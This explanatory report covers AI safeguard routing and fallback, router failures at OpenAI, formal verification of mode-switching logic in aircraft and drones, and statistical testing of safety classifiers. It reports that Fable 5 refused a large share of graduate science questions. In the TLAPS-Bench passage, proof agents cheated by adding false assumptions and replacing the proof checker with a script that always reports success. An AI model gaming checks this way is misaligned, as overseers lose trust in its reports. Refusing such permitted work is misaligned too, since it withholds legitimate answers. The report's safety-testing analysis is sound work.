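Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, scored Claude Fable 5 with and without fallback answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent with fallback answers, which put it in second place, and 55.56 per cent with refusals counted as failures, which put it 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent.

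The gap of 37.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6 per cent of the questions, and at most 44.4 per cent, since it answered 55.56 per cent correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89 per cent. Neither published score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. The higher score is close to what users get in the apps, and the lower score is what developers get from the API if they don't configure fallback.

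Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, had a similar problem. The safeguards diverted about 35 per cent of the tasks, sometimes after Fable 5 had already started work. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6 per cent. The combined rate was 22.0 per cent, behind 24.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (With 35 per cent of tasks diverted, a simple weighted average would be 21.0, so the testers may have combined the results differently.)

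The difference between 22.8 and 17.6 per cent does not show how much fallback lowered performance, because the tasks the classifiers diverted, many of them scientific, may have been harder for any model. A fair test would compare the same model on the same tasks with and without the safeguards.

Anthropic can run such a test because Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. It offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Some of that gap may be chance, but it is a much better estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance than the figures from Agents' Last Exam. Independent testers could not make this comparison when Fable 5 came out because they had no access to Mythos 5.

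A customer needs scores measured with safeguards on and with the fallback settings they will use. Someone judging how dangerous the model would be if an attacker got past the classifiers needs scores measured without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, and uses Mythos 5.2 for the cybersecurity and protein-design tests. Testers can also record which model produced each answer, as AISI's testing tool does automatically, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

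### Two routing failures at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models with a router that chose between fast answers and slower reasoning. Soon after the launch, the router failed for part of a day, and some questions that needed the reasoning model did not reach it. Users posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography and concluded that the new model was poor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "autoswitcher" had broken and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. OpenAI promised to adjust when the router switches models and show more clearly which model was answering.

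This failure affected the quality of answers but did not disable a safeguard. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced its plan to route people in distress and described it as an extension of the router it had recently introduced. A similar outage after that change could also have turned off a safeguard. Users would have been less likely to notice, because a missing safeguard does not produce obvious factual errors.

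The second failure was a false alarm. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses classifiers to send requests that look like cyberattacks to a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. In February 2026, a bug apparently caused the system to flag some users who had done nothing suspicious. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying user describes how Codex suddenly became slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. The problem later returned, even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI for cybersecurity work.

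According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), by April Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. But repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account until the user obtained approval or the restriction ended. Claude's fallback is narrower and applies to a single conversation. If a classifier keeps misreading one project in Codex, the user may lose the better model for all their other projects too.

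OpenAI's current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes a different response in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. An extra automated check may delay an answer, after which the product either continues or withholds the content. The page does not mention a change of model. If the extra check corrects a false alarm, the user may only have a short wait. If it repeats the mistake, the user gets no answer, whereas a Claude user would usually still get one from Opus.

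## Checking the switching logic before and after release

Eight safeguards that can each be on or off give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. In principle the system could move from any of these to any of the other 255, which makes 65,280 possible moves. Testing each move once, at a minute per test, would take 45 days nonstop. With 16 safeguards there would be about 4.3 billion moves, which would take more than 8,000 years to test. Real designs forbid most combinations, but someone has to check that the forbidden ones cannot occur. One test per move would also miss faults that depend on timing, such as the editing fault in the Therac-25.

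### How model checking works

A model checker is a program that does this search on a description of the system instead of the system itself. Engineers describe the modes as a finite machine, with a list of states and rules for moving between them, and state a property that should always hold. The program starts from the initial states and applies every rule it can until it has covered every state the machine can reach. If a state violates the property, the program prints the steps that led there, which engineers call a counterexample.

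Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, illustrate this with a microwave oven. The property is that the door is always closed while the oven is cooking. The checker needs only a few seconds to find a counterexample:

1. The user presses start with the door closed, and the oven begins to cook.
2. The user opens the door, and the oven goes on cooking.

Two rules applied at the second step. One suspended cooking because the door was open, and the other counted down the remaining time and stayed in cooking mode. The designer had given the countdown priority, so the oven would have cooked with the door open until the time ran out. After the designer swapped the priorities, the checker found no violation in any reachable state.

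Even this oven has 9.8 million reachable states, mostly because of its timer. For larger systems, some checkers use formulas that each describe a huge set of states, so they don't have to visit the states one by one.

### An autopilot that climbed past its altitude

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied the method to an error from a NASA simulator study of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. A crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture. While capture is armed, the autopilot will level off at the set altitude.

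Near 5,000 feet the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture, since the new mode would complete the levelling-off. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with capture still disarmed, so nothing limited the climb. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet ("Oops, it didn't arm"), and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500. The display had shown the disarming only by removing the word "ALT" from one window.

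Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode and whether capture was armed. A third variable stood for the pilot's belief that the aircraft would stop at the set altitude. This imaginary pilot assumes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The property was that the belief is always correct, and the checker found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

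| Event | Climb mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects the aircraft to level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the set altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes, correctly |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes, wrongly |

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby put this repair into the model, the checker found that a pilot who briefly held a lower altitude on the way up would disarm capture without knowing it. After Rushby corrected that, the checker found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling off to cancel capture, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling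 off, and the checker found no errors.

The last repair also changed the imaginary pilot by adding the knowledge that the button does nothing during levelling off. A real pilot who had not learned this could press the button and wrongly believe that capture was off. The final result therefore holds only for pilots who have been trained on this point.

Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. In that model, an indicator light was enough to prevent surprises if the pilot checked it before every action. The eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots suggests that real pilots check less often than that.

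The example has only a few states, and Rushby did not know whether it matched the real autopilot. But the check exposed a flaw in a repair that two experts had proposed after careful study, and each new version took only minutes to test.

### Checking aircraft logic at Rockwell Collins

The avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota used model checking on much larger systems. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) describes the first system in the table, a realistic model of flight guidance logic that was not an actual product. The other results come from the 2010 article and Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*.

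| Software | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance mode logic | 41 inputs, 16 linked state machines | 281 properties checked in under an hour, several errors found |
| FCS 5000 mode logic, for business and regional jets | 36 modes, 488 transitions | 26 errors, 17 of them found by the model checker |
| ADGS-2100 window manager, which decides what each cockpit screen shows | Five parts, the largest with about 10³⁷ reachable states | 563 properties checked, 98 errors found |
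| Logic for managing duplicate equipment on a Lockheed Martin drone | Three parts, the largest with about 6 × 10¹³ reachable states | 62 properties checked, 12 errors found |

Some errors in the flight guidance logic allowed two modes to be active when only one should have been, or none when the aircraft needed one. Another class of errors involved inputs that arrived together, such as when the pilot pressed a switch just as the system locked on to a navigation signal. Twenty-one inputs could change in the same step, too many for a person to consider every combination. The team gave each input a priority and used the checker to confirm that the new logic was safe.

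The team also used PVS, the proof program that NASA used for Simplex, to search for possible causes of mode confusion. They tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always has a visible effect. The proof failed because the logic ignored the switch when the aircraft was flying too fast and the guidance display was already on. Such a search can give designers a list of ignored inputs, but it can't determine which ones would confuse a pilot.

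On the drone, one team used model checking and found 12 errors. Another team wrote tests from the same requirements, spent almost half as much time and found none. The comparison is biased towards model checking because the testing was not a full test programme. Lockheed Martin also rated none of the 12 errors as severe enough to affect flight safety, and three concerned functions not yet written. The FCS 5000 engineers estimated the benefit more directly, judging that the usual tests and inspections could have missed 13 of the 17 errors that model checking found and would have been unlikely to find one other.

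Software that calculates with decimal numbers is harder to check. For another part of a drone's flight software, the team had to replace these numbers with less precise ones. The check could then find errors but could no longer prove that there were none.

### Proofs written with AI

Someone still has to turn requirements into exact properties, and the most demanding proofs need an expert. AI models now do part of this work. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn plain-English requirements into checks in the program's code, which a model checker then tested. On nine Lockheed Martin systems, including a simplified autopilot state machine, this method was 46.5 per cent accurate. NASA's existing tools had similar accuracy, but they need much more manual work and produced more false alarms. Claude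 sometimes misread a requirement, so people still had to review its work.

Newer models write whole proofs. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can prove properties of real systems described as state machines. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70. Most of the systems are databases and networks of computers, not vehicles, but the reasoning is similar. One property, for example, is that a group of servers never has two leaders in the same term of office. This cannot be proved one step at a time without further facts, so the agent added that every leader has votes from a majority and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share a server, so that server would have to vote twice for there to be two leaders in the same term.

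Such a proof can cover any number of servers, whereas a model checker usually has to fix the number. But some agents cheated. One added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Another relied on a step it had not proved, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The researchers now lock the original description, trace every step a proof relies on, and check the result on a clean system the agent cannot alter.

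### What a proof leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the property and the model that engineers supply. One risk is that the requirement is wrong. The flight guidance team tried to prove that pressing the heading switch always selects heading mode. This was false if a more important input arrived at the same time, or if that side of the duplicated system was inactive. The team decided that the logic was right and rewrote the requirement. The failed check exposed this mistake, but a check passes if the logic and the requirement contain the same mistake.

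This happened in *PLCWorld* (2026), by Kim, Lee and colleagues, which tests AI-written programs for industrial equipment in a simulated plant. One program had to make a gripper release an object onto a receiver. An AI workflow wrote both the program and the properties for checking it, and both required the receiver to confirm that it had the object before the gripper opened. The program passed its checks, but the gripper never opened, because the receiver could not confirm an object it did not yet have. This is a common-cause failure of the program and its check. Someone who knows the equipment should therefore write or at least review the properties, separately from whoever writes the program.

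Checks can also miss wrong assumptions about sensors. To keep their search small, the flight guidance team replaced comparisons such as "altitude above the set value" with a yes-or-no input. The checker tried both answers in every situation, but it could not detect that the altimeter was wrong. On XL Airways 888T, the protection logic could have passed any check of its modes and still failed to act with two sensors frozen. Engineers can include faults in the model, but only the kinds they think of. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) adds noise and sensor failures to a standard airliner example.

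The running code may also differ from the model. Rockwell Collins reduced this risk by automatically translating the engineers' design into the checker's language and generating the code from the same design. By the end of the window manager project, the developers were rechecking their properties after every design change.

When no such design exists, AI agents can write a model from the code. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) records what the real program does and confirms that the model allows the same behaviour. If the model checker finds a violation, the agents reproduce it in the real program before reporting a bug. *Specula* found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 reported to them. This shows that the method finds real bugs, but the systems may still contain others.

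*ESBMC-PLC* (2026) checks ladder diagrams, a graphical language for programming plant controllers. It also confirms that its translation of each diagram behaves like the compiled program over one cycle. It proved 127 program variants safe, whereas checking the compiled code directly proved only two of them safe. In two groups of programs whose safety depended on earlier events, it found the bugs but could not prove any of the correct versions safe. This limitation matters for switching layers because timers and latched switches depend on earlier events.

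### Hazard analysis and deliberate faults

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed, helps engineers find missing requirements. They first list the harms to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including operators and managers. For each command, they then ask how it could be dangerous even if every component works as designed. There are four possibilities, which cases from earlier in this report illustrate:

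| How a command can be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The stall protection on XL Airways 888T |
| It comes when it does harm | Cruise's command to pull over with a person under the car |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Uber's emergency braking, after a one-second delay |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The Spanish train's speed supervision, which would have ended 4 km before the curve |

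Finally, the engineers identify what could cause each dangerous command, such as a false reading or a wrong belief, and write a requirement to prevent it. They can then give that requirement to a model checker.

Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues (2014) tried STPA on the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed Japanese cargo spacecraft. They identified all the dangerous scenarios in the analysis that engineers had used to certify the spacecraft, as well as causes that the earlier analysis had missed. Leveson invented STPA, so this was not an independent test. The results also depend on who does the analysis. The table is easy to fill in after the accidents, but a team at Cruise would have had to think beforehand of the possibility that a person could be under the car.

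Fault injection tests the real software by causing faults on purpose. *Avis* (2021) makes a drone's sensors fail just as its software changes mode, when mishandling the failure is especially likely to matter. It found 10 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used flight control programs.

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) sent mode commands to a simulated search-and-rescue drone at different moments, sometimes with wind or poor satellite signals. Only 77 of 11,160 test flights failed, but these revealed seven separate faults in how the drone handled modes. Its developers had found just one of the seven in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

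One fault concerned a pilot trying to take manual control during take-off:

| Delay before the pilot's command | Flights in which the drone ignored it |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

The team had not known that the drone accepted the command only after it had left its first take-off mode. A test that always waited ten seconds would have passed every time. The tests also produced three false alarms, because the rules for judging a flight did not account for PX4 treating certain commands as the same mode. Fault injection, unlike model checking, cannot show that no faults remain.

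### Why trained classifiers need a different kind of evidence

A guard router has no written rule for what makes a request dangerous, so engineers have no rule to prove correct, but they can still check the ordinary code around the classifier. They can set up the model checker so that the classifier may return any verdict at any time, or none. Then they can try to prove, for example, that no answer reaches the user before the classifier has responded, and that a request goes to the stricter model if the classifier crashes. Such a proof holds however bad the classifier is, much as a Simplex proof holds for any advanced controller. But only tests can show how often the classifier recognises a dangerous request.

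The number of tests limits what they can show. If a router misses a share p of dangerous requests, the chance that it misses none in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small.

This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If a router misses nothing in 3,000 tests, its miss rate is therefore below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Each miss raises the number of tests needed:

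| Misses in the test | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Tests needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |

All of these tests must use dangerous requests. If 1 in 10,000 user requests is dangerous, a company would have to search 30 million to collect 3,000 dangerous ones. Most developers therefore write test requests or have an AI model write them, and many of these may be variations on the same idea. If 3,000 requests are rewordings of 100 originals, and the router treats all versions of an original alike, they count as only 100 tests. Even if the router misses none of them, the result shows only that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent.

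The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, so developers hold out whole categories of requests to see how well a router handles new ones. It doesn't cover attackers, who can keep changing a request until the router misses it. A router that misses one in a million randomly chosen dangerous requests could still miss a wording that works every time an attacker uses it. A claim of one in a million is therefore hard to support for any router that people are trying to defeat.

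### Checks after release

Tests cannot cover every situation, so operators need to keep checking the switching layer while it is in use. On some NASA drones, a separate program monitors the other components and warns of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal, before they happen. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026), the engineers proved that this program's code matches its specification and used randomised tests to check that it would not crash.

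The simplest check is to log every switch. A useful entry includes the time, the old and new modes, the readings, the condition that caused the switch and the software version. The log should also include occasions when the layer nearly switched. For example, if Airbus had counted how often the A330's filter held an old value, it might have noticed the spikes of 2006, two years before the accident on Qantas 72.

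Logs also let developers replay old cases whenever they retrain a classifier. They should compare the results case by case, because a better total can hide new faults. For example, if an old router misses 50 of 5,000 dangerous requests and a new one misses 40, the new router may have fixed 35 misses and introduced 25 others, perhaps all on one topic. Developers also need to keep some old cases out of the training data, or the replay will only show that the router has learned those cases.

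An alarm on the switching rate can reveal a sudden breakdown. In this invented example, a router handles 100,000 requests an hour and normally flags 1 per cent of them:

| Situation | Requests flagged per hour |
|---|---|
| Normal | About 1,000, and almost always between 870 and 1,130 |
| The router fails for a fifth of all requests | About 800 |
| The router misses every dangerous request but otherwise works normally | About 990 |

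The alarm would catch the first failure within an hour. The breakdown of GPT-5's router in August 2025 was probably of this kind. The second failure is far more dangerous, but it would barely change the total because only about 10 of the 100,000 requests are dangerous. Real traffic varies with the time of day and the news, so the alarm would need wider limits than these.

The operator can detect a loss of protection by regularly sending the router dangerous test requests whose correct route is known. If the router normally misses two of 200 such requests an hour, a rise to 20 is easy to see. The operator has to change the requests often, because a router may still recognise familiar ones after it has become worse at recognising others.

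The operator can also run the specialist checks on a random sample of requests that took the null route. If 4 per cent of dangerous requests take that route, as in the earlier illustration, about 1 in 250,000 requests on it is dangerous. By the same rule of three, the sample would need about 750,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous request.
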